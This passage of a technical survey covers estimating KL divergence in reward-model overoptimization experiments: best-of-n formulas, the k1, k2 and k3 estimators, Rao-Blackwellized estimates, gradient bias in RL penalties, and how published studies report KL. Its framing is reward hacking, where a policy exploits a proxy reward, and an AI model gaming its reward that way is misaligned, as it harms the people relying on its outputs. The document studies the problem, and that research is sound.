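The pass probability w is usually unknown, but the number of draws M carries information about it. Averaging log M gives too low a value, because the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average, and M averages 1/w. Beirami and colleagues prove that a harmonic number removes the bias:

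KL = average of H_{M−1}, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

A success on the first draw counts as 0 nats, on the third as 1.5, and on the sixth as 2.28. The estimator needs no log-probabilities. Its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28 nats, however strict the threshold, which follows from a standard series for squared harmonic numbers. Averaging over 1,000 independent runs therefore brings the standard error to 0.04 nats or less.

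### Reward at every n from one pool

Best-of-n experiments also have to estimate the gold reward at each n. Doing so directly takes many responses, since one run of best-of-1,000 uses 1,000 responses and yields a single gold score. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, introduced a method that needs fewer. It draws a pool of N responses once, then averages the gold score of the winner over every possible subset of size n.

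Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst to best. The response at position i wins exactly those subsets that contain it and n−1 responses from below it, so its weight in the average is

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs, and the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The weighted average of the gold scores is unbiased for every n up to N, and the same pool serves for all of them.

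The estimate becomes less precise as n approaches N. The top response has weight n/N, so it accounts for half of the weight in a prompt's estimate at n = N/2 and all of it at n = N. Neighboring points on the curve also share almost all of their data, so the curve looks smooth even when it is inaccurate.

Aouad and colleagues used this method with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. At n = 8,192, their reward is therefore an average over 128 responses, one per prompt. They calculated the horizontal coordinate with the ordinary formula. The subset weights could give a better coordinate, because they can be used to average any quantity computed for the winning response. Replacing each response's gold score with its K̂ gives the average of the corrected estimator at every n, without sampling more responses.

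### Exponential tilting on a pool

The same pool can stand in for the exponentially tilted policy, which nobody can sample directly. When the penalty subtracted from the average proxy reward is KL/β, that policy is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z,

where r is the proxy reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a more heavily optimized policy. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, drawing even one token from this policy would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

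Aouad and colleagues approximate it by treating the N pooled responses as the whole reference policy, each with probability 1/N. Response i gets the tilted weight w_i = exp(β·r_i) / Σ_j exp(β·r_j), and the pool's KL is

Σ_i w_i · log(N·w_i) = log N − H(w),

where H(w) = −Σ_i w_i·log w_i is the entropy of the weights. For four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, the weights are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, and the KL is 0.44 nats. Aouad and colleagues compute this value for each prompt and average it, then repeat for other values of β to trace out a curve.

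Repeated responses don't distort this KL. If the model gives the same answer every time, the weights stay at 1/N and the KL is correctly zero, whereas the best-of-n formula gives 8.01 nats at n = 8,192. The best-of-n curve in that experiment therefore overstates the KL on predictable prompts, while the tilting curve doesn't, even though both use the same pool.

The pool's KL is exact for the pool but only an estimate of the language model's KL. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that this estimate converges to the true KL of the tilted policy as N grows, and that its average never exceeds the true value by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats. Their numerical search suggests the largest average excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

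They also show that soft best-of-n is never farther from the reference policy than the tilted policy. In the earlier example with uniform ranks, n = 1,000 and β = 5, this result lowers the upper bound on KL from 4.9 nats to 0.65. The pool's average KL is a second upper bound, which an experimenter can estimate without knowing the tilted policy's KL. In simulations with known distributions, Phan and colleagues found that averaging over 16 pools gave a reliable upper bound.

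### The pool's ceiling

Entropy is never negative, so log N − H(w) can't exceed log N. With 8,192 responses, the maximum is 9.01 nats for any reweighting of the pool, however large β is. A policy reaches this maximum when it puts all its weight on one response.

The two calculations diverge near that limit, for example at best-of-8,192, the far right of the plot. Within a single pool, best-of-8,192 always picks the top response, so the pool's KL is 9.01 nats. The formula gives 8.01, one nat lower, because a fresh pool would have a different top response, and the actual policy spreads its probability over all the possible top responses.

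Even below the ceiling, the KL estimated from the pool can be far too low. A heavily tilted policy favors responses that the reference policy almost never produces, and a small pool is unlikely to contain any of them. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the required sample size grows roughly as exp(KL), which is about 150 responses for 5 nats, 22,000 for 10 nats, and 485 million for 20 nats. On average, the estimate exceeds the true KL by at most 0.69 nats, but there is no such limit on how far it can fall below.

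A better estimator using the same samples wouldn't remove the ceiling. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method using only N samples from the reference policy can guarantee, with high confidence and for every distribution, that the KL is above log N. This holds even if the method can use the optimized policy's exact probabilities. The proof alters the reference policy so that each response has a 1/N chance of coming from the optimized policy instead. The KL from this altered reference is at most log N, because it gives every response at least 1/N of the probability that the optimized policy does. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N draws from it include none of the substituted responses and are indistinguishable from draws from the original. A method that reported more than log N with high confidence for the original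 would therefore be wrong too often on the altered one.

The limit applies to methods that only draw samples from the reference policy. KL estimates for RL policies also use the reference model's probability for each response, so RL curves can extend past 100 nats with far fewer than exp(100) samples.

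## Bias and variance of sampled KL estimates for trained policies

### Three estimators from one ratio

Averaging log-ratios over sampled responses is not the only way to estimate a trained policy's KL. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that predates the scaling-law experiments with Gao and Hilton, compared that estimator, k1, with two others. All three start from the ratio

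r = π_ref(y) / π(y),

which is below 1 if optimization made the response more likely and above 1 if it made the response less likely. The estimators are

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ · (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

and the experimenter averages one of them over the sampled responses.

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its expected value is the KL. A single value is negative whenever r is above 1. Unless the two policies are identical, some responses must have r above 1, because probabilities add up to 1 and a policy can't raise some without lowering others. If a small sample happens to contain many such responses, the whole estimate is negative.

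k3 is k1 plus the term r − 1. The expected value of r is

Σ_y π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1,

so the extra term averages to zero and k3 is unbiased too. It also can't be negative, because log r is never larger than r − 1. The line r − 1 touches the curve log r at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, and k3 is the vertical gap between them. Statisticians call a term like r − 1 a control variate: it has a known average and tends to be high when k1 is low, so adding it can cancel some of the noise.

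Unlike k1, k3 is unbiased only if the policy can still produce every response that the reference policy can. If the policy drops responses that make up a share s of the reference policy's probability, r averages 1 − s instead of 1, and k3 is on average s nats too low.

k2 can't be negative either, but its expected value is not the KL. Schulman's argument for it is that the two agree closely when the policies are nearly identical. The earlier yes/no example, in which optimization raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, shows all three at work on a KL of 0.368 nats.

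| | Value for "yes" (90% of samples) | Value for "no" (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

k2 is the steadiest of the three but is 23% too low. k3 is slightly noisier than k1 here, even though it is never negative.

### Schulman's Gaussian test

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of unit-variance normal distributions, for which the exact KL is half the squared distance between the means. The results below, from 10 million samples, are relative to the true KL.

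| | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the shorter distance, k3 needs about 200 samples to get the standard error down to 10% of the KL, while k1 needs 40,000. At 0.5 nats, k3 has lost almost all of this advantage, and k2 has become badly biased, which more samples don't fix. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, ran a similar comparison and found that k2 beat k1 when samples were few but stopped improving as they added more.

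Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, and his post has made k3 popular in RL code. But his test only went up to a KL of 0.5 nats, which is near the low end of the range in an overoptimization plot.

### Why the ranking reverses

The same Gaussian example has an exact solution at any distance. If the optimized policy is a normal distribution with mean μ and the reference policy is one with mean 0, both with unit variance, the KL is μ²/2.

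1. Write a sample as y = μ + z, where z is standard normal noise. Then log r = −μz − μ²/2.
2. k1 is therefore μ²/2 + μz, which has variance μ².
3. The ratio r is the exponential of a normal variable. Its mean is 1, as it must be, and its variance is exp(μ²) − 1.
4. The covariance between k1 and r is −μ². This agrees with a general result of Amini and colleagues, who prove that the covariance is always minus the sum of the KL and the swapped KL. Here each of those is μ²/2.
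5. Adding the two variances and twice the covariance gives Var(k3) = exp(μ²) − 1 − μ².

The two variances are equal when exp(μ²) = 1 + 2μ², at μ² ≈ 1.26, or a KL of about 0.63 nats. Above that KL, k3 is the noisier estimator, and the gap grows quickly. The standard deviation of k1 is √(2·KL), while that of k3 is close to exp(KL) once the KL exceeds about 2 nats.

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 | Expected value of k2 |
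|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 148 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 22,026 | 60 |

At 10 nats, a standard error of 0.1 requires 2,000 samples with k1 and about 49 billion with k3. The relative error of k1 falls as the policy moves away from the initial policy, because its standard deviation, √(2·KL), grows more slowly than the KL.

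The huge standard deviation of k3 does not show up in a typical sample. At a KL of 10 nats, r is nearly zero for almost every response the policy writes, so k3 is about k1 − 1. The average of r is 1 only because extremely rare responses have extremely large ratios. A sample that contains none of these responses gives steady, plausible values that average about 1 nat too low.

Schulman noted that k1 + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any λ. He chose λ = 1 because the best value is hard to calculate and λ = 1 guarantees a non-negative result. In the Gaussian example, the best λ is μ²/(exp(μ²) − 1). This is 0.995 at 0.005 nats, so λ = 1 is an excellent choice there. The best λ falls to 0.58 at 0.5 nats and to about 0.00000004 at 10 nats, which amounts to using k1.

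### Whole responses and single tokens

Two different calculations go by the name k3. The first uses the ratio for the whole response, as above. The second computes k3 separately for each token, using the ratio r_t of the two models' next-token probabilities, and adds up the results:

Σ_t (r_t − 1 − log r_t).

Summing k1 over tokens gives the same value as computing it on the whole response, because the logs of the token ratios add up to the log of the response ratio. For k3 the logs still add up, but summing over tokens changes the control variate from r − 1 to the sum of the terms r_t − 1. Each of those terms averages to zero given the text so far, by the same cancellation as before, so the token version is also an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof.

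The estimators differ greatly in noise. If a response has 200 tokens that each contribute 0.05 nats, and each token is an independent copy of the Gaussian example, the total KL is 10 nats. The standard deviation is 4.5 nats for k1, 22,026 nats for k3 computed on the whole response, and 1.0 nats for k3 summed over tokens. k3 has low variance when the probability ratio is close to 1, which is true of each token's ratio but not of their product.

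That result depends on the divergence being spread over many tokens. If the same 10 nats came from five tokens at 2 nats each, the standard deviation of the summed k3 would be about 16 nats, and k1 would again be the better choice. Real policies probably diverge this much at some tokens. If the reference policy picks a token half the time and the optimized policy picks it once in a thousand, that token adds 493 to the summed k3 whenever it appears in a sample.

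### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

Both versions of k3 look only at the tokens the policy happened to choose. But at each position, the two models give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of these probabilities. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Sample a response from the optimized policy.
2. At each position, take the text so far and get both models' full next-token distributions.
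3. Compute the exact KL between those two distributions by summing over the vocabulary.
4. Add up the results over all positions, including the one where the response ends.
5. Average over responses, then over prompts.

This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, in this case the text so far. In the yes/no example, k1 returns 0.59 or −1.61 depending on the draw, while the Rao-Blackwellized estimator always returns 0.368. On longer responses it still varies, because the KL at each token depends on the sampled text before it. Its unbiasedness follows from the token-by-token formula for sequence-level KL, and it can't be negative because every term is a true KL.

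Amini and colleagues also present a theorem that the estimator's variance never exceeds that of k1. The inequality holds at each position but doesn't carry over to the sum. Their proof treats the terms at different positions as if they came from independent responses, but an early token can affect later terms.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can have higher variance than k1, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference policy writes "yes" half the time and stops. Otherwise it writes "no" followed by one of several reasons. A checker accepts "yes" and only one of the reasons, which the policy gives one time in nine after "no". Let the optimized policy be the reference policy restricted to responses that the checker accepts. It writes "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with the accepted reason with probability 0.1. Both responses have become 1.8 times as likely, so k1 is log 1.8, or 0.588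 nats, for every sample and has no variance. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator returns 0.368 after "yes" and 2.565 after "no". Its average is also 0.588, but its standard deviation is 0.66.

The example is artificial, though a policy trained hard against a pass/fail check could come to resemble it. For policies trained against a learned reward model, experiments are needed to determine whether Rao-Blackwellization reduces the noise.

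Calculating the exact KL adds little computation, because a model already scores every vocabulary entry to produce a token, and the KL needs only a few more operations per entry. Memory can be a bigger problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives a range of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens for modern vocabularies. With 130,000 tokens and two bytes per number, storing both models' distributions for an 847-token response takes about 440 megabytes. An experimenter who only wants to measure KL can process a few positions at a time and discard the distributions, but training code usually has to keep them to update the weights.

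Zhang and Ba compromise by computing the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens under the optimized policy and sampling one more token from the rest. They multiply that token's log-ratio by the total probability of the rest, which keeps the estimate unbiased for any k. Leaving out the rest is simpler but introduces a bias. In the yes/no example with k = 1, the truncated sum is 0.529 nats, above the true 0.368, because the missing term for "no" is negative. In their search-agent experiments with k = 32, the average score was almost the same without the extra token (42.2%) as with it (42.3%). This comparison tests the truncated sum in training, so it provides little evidence about the sum's accuracy as a measurement.

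### The GPT-2 experiment

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a language model, at a much larger KL than in the Gaussian test. Their reference policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already fine-tuned on IMDB movie reviews. They trained it further on 5,000 examples to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each prompt, they sampled four responses, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive response in each pair.

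To measure the KL, they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each from the trained policy. They then split the responses into batches of 1, 5 or 10 per prompt, calculated each estimate on every batch, and recorded the average and standard deviation across batches.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
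| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on the whole response | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with a tuned multiplier | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The ± values are for averages over all 512 prompts, so the noise for a single prompt is about √512, or 23, times larger. For k1, this is 3.6 nats per response. The Gaussian formula gives √(2 × 6.76) = 3.7, which suggests the simple example is a reasonable guide to k1 on this policy.

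Whole-response k3 is 16 times as noisy as k1. Tuning the multiplier on 1,000 samples removes the extra noise but does not improve on k1, as the Gaussian calculation would suggest at this distance. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response by its chance of appearing in the sample, doesn't improve on k1 either. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator has roughly half the variance of k1, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision.

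The average for k3 is also 0.48 nats too low, even though k3 is unbiased in theory. Since k3 and k1 differ only by r − 1 and both used the same responses, r must have averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this bias to numerical instability in computing the ratio. The same shortfall could occur without any numerical error if the samples missed rare responses that together make up about half of the reference policy's probability. The 0.48 figure is the same in all three columns because every column reuses the same 4,000 responses per prompt, so the columns provide only one observation of the bias.

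Negative reviews are the likely cause. They were common before training and almost disappeared after it, so their ratios are very large. Suppose the reference policy writes a negative review 30% of the time after some prompt and the trained policy does so once in 10,000 tries. A typical negative review then has a ratio of about 3,000. A set of 4,000 samples has a 67% chance of containing no negative reviews, in which case k3 is 0.3 nats too low. A single negative review raises the k3 estimate by 0.75 nats, making it 0.45 nats too high. The same review changes the k1 average by about 0.002 nats.

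Amini and colleagues found this pattern for individual prompts. k3 was much noisier after neutral prompts and after negative ones, where the reference policy would be more likely to write a negative review, than after a positive prompt. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator was consistently the least noisy. They didn't test k3 summed over tokens, the version RL libraries usually implement, so the ±2.54 is not evidence against that version.

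k1 appears accurate enough for plotting an overoptimization curve. With one response to each of 512 prompts, it estimates the KL to within about 2%, which puts the point at d = 2.60 ± 0.03 on a square-root axis. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator narrows the error to ± 0.02, a difference too small to see on most plots. Whole-response k3 would put the average point at d = 2.51, with individual measurements scattered widely around it. All of these errors are calculated with the prompts held fixed, and a different set of 512 prompts could move the average by more than any of the error bars.

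k1 is weakest near the start of a run. If the true KL is 0.005 nats, the Gaussian formula gives k1 a standard error of 0.0044 nats with 512 responses, so about one measurement in eight is negative. A negative estimate has no square root and can't go on a d axis at all. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator and the token version of k3 avoid this problem.

### Estimating KL and differentiating it

RL code also often uses k1, k2 or k3 to penalize KL during training. This requires the gradient of the KL, which is how the KL changes with each of the policy's weights. Tang and Munos show that an estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient.

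The policy's weights affect the expected value of an estimator in two ways. They change the value for each response, and they change how often the policy writes that response. Software that differentiates the estimate on a fixed batch of samples captures only the first effect. In the yes/no example, with the probability of "yes" at 0.9, the true KL rises by 2.20 nats per unit increase in that probability. Differentiating the estimators and averaging over samples gives:

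- 0 for k1, at any probability, so the penalty only adds noise
- 2.20 for k2, which is correct even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself
- 4.44 for k3, which is the slope of the swapped KL, with the reference policy first

Shah and colleagues tested how this affects real training runs by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with a checker as the reward and the KL penalty applied in four ways. Putting the penalty "in the reward" means subtracting the estimate from the reward as a plain number, so that RL favors responses with a higher total. Putting it "in the loss" means differentiating the estimate directly.

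| Estimator and position | Gradient of the sequence-level KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| k1 in the loss | biased, averages zero | unstable at some penalty strengths |
| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

The last configuration, popularized by GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm for reasoning models, was stable but did worse than k1 in the reward. With the weakest penalty, Qwen's average accuracy with k1 in the reward was higher by a relative 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss captures both effects of the weights and gives an unbiased gradient for k1 or k3. In a further test on Qwen, both combinations did better than k3 in the loss alone.

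Other groups have found different remedies. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the gradient by multiplying k3 by the ratio between the current policy's probability for a token and that of the older policy that generated it. According to the report, ordinary k3 does worst on tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference policy. In the yes/no example, "no" is such a token, and it accounts for 4.0 of the incorrect slope of 4.44. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) works with whole responses because it covers models that don't write strictly from left to right. This means k3 contains the exponential of a whole-response log-ratio. A run with k1 in the loss drove the KL estimate far below zero while the gradients grew out of control. The paper's final method uses k2.

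Even with the gradient corrected at each token, researchers must choose whether to count only a token's effect on the KL at its own position or also its effect on the text that follows. Tang and Munos point out that penalties computed token by token miss the second effect. Zhang and Ba argue that leaving it out is better for long chains of reasoning. Their main evidence is that WARP, an earlier method that penalizes sequence-level KL, averaged 10.6% on search tasks, while ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

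Tang and Munos show that using k3 in the loss leads to a different final policy, even with perfect optimization. With the correct penalty, the best policy is the exponentially tilted one. With the swapped penalty, it is proportional to π_ref(y)/(λ − reward), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, the reference policy is evenly split, and the penalty coefficient is 0.5. The correct penalty gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 and a KL of 0.33 nats, while the swapped penalty gives 0.81 and 0.21 nats. With more than two possible responses, the two penalties generally produce different policies even at the same KL, and the swapped penalty can't achieve more proxy reward than exponential tilting at that KL.

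A noisy gradient can change the path of training even if it is unbiased. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a k1-based gradient and 18 with a Rao-Blackwellized one, across a range of penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao-Blackwellized gradient, as were 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Two runs with the same optimizer and nominal penalty can therefore have different reward curves if their code computes the gradient differently.

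A biased gradient changes which policy training produces, and so where it falls on the KL axis, but it doesn't bias the measurement of that policy's KL. The measurement involves sampling responses and comparing probabilities, with no differentiation. k1 therefore gives an unbiased estimate whether the policy was trained with k3 in the loss, k1 in the reward, or no penalty at all.

The samples must come from the policy whose KL the plot shows. RL code often generates a large batch of responses and then updates the weights several times, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. Amini and colleagues describe the estimate that common PPO libraries use in this case. It weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the current and older policies, but its log-ratio still compares the older policy with the reference policy. Its expected value is therefore lower than the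 current policy's KL by the KL between the current policy and the older one. This gap is usually small because PPO limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. Using the current policy's probability in the log-ratio, with the same weights, removes the gap. For a plot, it is simpler to sample new responses from the saved model.

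## How published experiments compute and report KL

To interpret a reported KL value, a reader needs to know which estimator produced it, whether it covers whole responses or single tokens, and which reference distribution it is measured against. Gold-reward studies often leave out at least one of these details, and some common ways of sampling text change the value even when the estimator is sound.

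### What the studies report

Gao and colleagues measure the KL of their RL policies from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations. They don't report the estimator they used for the RL curves, the number of prompts or the sampling error. Schulman, a coauthor, had earlier compared KL estimators, but that comparison doesn't show which one they used.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods. Instead of a gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often a policy's summary beat the one in the dataset. They measured KL on 256 held-out prompts at temperature 1.0, with responses of up to 512 tokens, but they don't name an estimator either. They report no error bars, and explain in their conference checklist that they didn't have the resources to repeat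 each training run. If they averaged k1 over one response per prompt, the Gaussian example gives a standard error of 0.28 nats at a KL of 10, before counting variation between prompts. Variation between training runs is probably a larger source of uncertainty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, correctly call the best-of-n formula an upper bound. They stopped at n = 32 for dialogue and n = 64 for summarization, where the formula gives 2.5 and 3.2 nats. Each of their RL points is a separate run with its own KL penalty, trained roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues instead took points from a single run as it trained. Eisenstein and colleagues object to this because longer training could find another policy with the same KL and a higher reward. A point at 5 nats can therefore come from a partly trained policy in one study and a converged one in another.

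Aouad and colleagues avoid most of these problems. They call the formula the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate" and plot their best-of-n curves against n itself. Their main result compares the height of the gold peak across different amounts of preference data, so an error in the horizontal coordinate wouldn't change it. They didn't train a policy with RL, so they didn't have to estimate an RL policy's KL.

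The table covers the policies for which the best-of-n formula doesn't apply.

| Study | Estimator | Unit | Prompts | Reference policy | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | not named | not stated | not stated | fine-tuned GPT-3 | none on KL |
| Coste and colleagues | k2 | not stated | 1,000 for best-of-n | "initial (pretrained)" model | standard deviation over three runs in the main plot |
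| Rafailov and colleagues | not named | whole response, by definition | 256 | fine-tuned Pythia | none |
| Aouad and colleagues | exact on a pool of 8,192 responses | whole response | 128 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none on KL |

### What 150 means on a k2 axis

In the table, only Coste and colleagues name an estimator for an RL policy, and they chose k2. They rejected k1 because it is noisy and can be negative. These drawbacks matter near the start of a run, but the paper's plots extend to an estimated KL of 150, where the bias of k2 is a much bigger problem.

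The size of the gap between k2 and the true KL depends on whether they squared the log-ratio of the whole response or of each token, which their appendix doesn't specify. If they used the whole response, the expected value of k2 is at least KL²/2, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. A k2 of 150 would then mean a true KL of at most 17.3 nats, or about 16 in the Gaussian example, where k2 averages KL + KL²/2.

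If they computed k2 for each token and summed the results, a reading of 150 would correspond to a true KL of about 121 nats. This assumes 256-token answers, their maximum length, with Gaussian log-ratios and the divergence spread evenly across tokens. The same plotted point could therefore represent a policy 16 or 121 nats from the reference, depending on how they computed k2.

The ambiguity also affects the comparison with best-of-n. The best-of-n curves end at 8.4 nats by the formula. In the Gaussian example, a PPO policy with a true KL of 8.4 nats would appear at 44 on an axis that uses whole-response k2 and at 8.5 on one that uses token-level k2. So the estimator may account for some of the difference between the PPO and best-of-n horizontal scales.

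In the Gaussian example, whole-response k2 is close to KL²/2 far from the reference policy, so its square root is roughly 0.7 times the KL. An axis labeled as the square root of KL would then be nearly proportional to KL itself, changing the shape of any curve plotted on it.

### Text from a different sampler

The sampled estimators assume that the optimized policy wrote the responses. Suppose some other sampler q wrote them, and the experimenter still averages log(π/π_ref), using the full probabilities of both models. The expected reading is

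E_q[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π).

The second term is zero only if q and π are the same. If q is closer to the reference policy than to the optimized one, the average is negative. Sampling noise can also make a k1 estimate negative, but this average stays negative however many responses the experimenter draws.

Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p. Suppose the reference policy says "yes" with probability 0.95 and the optimized policy says it with probability 0.9. The true KL is 0.021 nats. With top-p at 0.9, the optimized policy always says "yes", and every sample gives a KL estimate of log(0.9/0.95), or −0.054 nats. If the probabilities are swapped, every sample gives +0.054 nats, about three times the true value of 0.017. The sign of the error depends on whether training has flattened or sharpened the distribution.

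Switching to k2 or k3 avoids the negative estimate but doesn't fix the error. In the first case, both estimators give about 0.0015 nats, which looks plausible but is only a fourteenth of the true KL.

A temperature below 1 has a similar effect, because it also favors likely tokens. If the reference policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the optimized policy gives it 0.6, the true KL is 0.023 nats, but sampling the optimized policy at temperature 0.5 gives an average k1 of −0.018.

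Applying top-p to both models before comparing them can make the KL infinite, because the optimized policy may keep a token that the reference policy has cut. The safest choice for measuring KL is temperature 1 with no cut-off, even if the deployed model will use other settings.

Readers can check whether sampling changed the model's distribution only if a paper lists every sampling setting. Shah and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which would leave the distribution unchanged, but they also list min-p at 1.0. Min-p removes any token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's, so a value of 1.0 would leave only the top token. The value may be a typo, since they averaged accuracy over 32 answers to each question, which would serve no purpose if the answers were identical.

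**Samples from an older policy.** If the text and the policy probabilities both come from a policy a few updates old, the result is a valid estimate of that policy's KL, but it is plotted at the wrong training step. If the text comes from the older policy but the code uses the current policy's probabilities, the identity above applies, with the older policy as q.

Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty, which gives a rough estimate of the error from using older text. At update 100, with text from update 90, the older policy's KL is 81% of the current policy's. Scoring the same text with the current policy gives 80% of the current policy's KL in the Gaussian example. With text from update 80, the two figures are 64% and 60%. The second figure is negative if the older policy is less than half as far from the reference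 as the current one, measured by d.

Lags of this size occur in practice. Shah and colleagues trained models at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which limit how many updates text generation can fall behind. Weighting responses by probability ratios can correct for the lag, but Shah and colleagues warn that whole-response weights have high variance when responses are long. The error shrinks as training goes on, because a fixed lag becomes a smaller share of the run so far.

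Many RL systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute probabilities for training with another. Even with the same weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. In effect, the generating program is a separate sampler q.

The consequences depend on which probabilities enter the log-ratio:

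- If the training program supplies both, the reading is KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π). It is exactly zero at the start of training, so comparing the reference policy with itself won't reveal the mismatch.
- If the generating program supplies the policy's probabilities and the training program supplies the reference policy's, the reading is KL(q‖π_ref). This is the right divergence for the text actually produced, but it starts above zero.

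With 800-token responses, a hypothetical mismatch of 0.001 nats per token would make the second reading start at 0.8 nats. This offset hardly matters at 50 nats, but on a square-root axis it would put the untrained model at d = 0.89 and distort the early part of the curve.

For one set of plots, Rafailov and colleagues estimated KL(π_ref‖π), which calls for samples from the reference policy π_ref rather than the optimized policy π. They used the preferred summaries in their dataset instead, reasoning that the reference policy had been fine-tuned on them. If q is the distribution of those summaries, the negative of the average log(π/π_ref) is KL(q‖π) − KL(q‖π_ref). This equals KL(π_ref‖π) if π_ref matches q, and is otherwise an approximation of unknown accuracy.

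### Sums, means and response length

Training software often logs KL as a mean over tokens instead of a sum over each response, and the label may not show which was used. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models, describes one logged quantity only as the mean KL divergence between the current and reference policies. Its entry for the KL penalty specifies that the per-token KL is summed over each response and multiplied by the penalty coefficient. Its entry for entropy mentions a "mean token-level" value, but the formula sums over tokens before averaging over responses.

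Normalization during training can also turn a sum into a mean. Shah and colleagues divide their training objective by the number of tokens in the batch. Code that logged a KL term after that division would report it in nats per token.

If KL stays at 0.05 nats per token while responses grow from 200 tokens to 800, KL per response rises from 10 nats to 40, or from 3.2 to 6.3 in d = √KL. Both the per-token and per-response measurements are correct. The distribution over whole responses has moved farther, but a reader who sees only the per-response value could wrongly conclude that the policy's word choices had changed four times as much.

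Gold-reward experiments do produce this kind of growth. Coste and colleagues found that PPO against a single reward model led to very long, repetitive answers, while best-of-n answers stayed shorter. Rafailov and colleagues regressed each response's log-ratio (its k1 value) on its length. Length explained much more of the variation in log-ratio for their 1-billion-parameter model than for their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. When the fit is good, the slope is roughly the drift in nats per token, and a response's length largely determines how much it adds to the measured KL.

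If a paper reports the average response length, readers can convert between KL per response and KL per token, provided the per-token mean is taken over all tokens pooled together. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and 9 nats. The average per response is 9.5 nats. Pooling the tokens gives 19/1,000, or 0.019 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 500 recovers 9.5. Averaging the two responses' per-token means gives 0.055 instead, which multiplied by 500 is 27.5 rather than 9.5.

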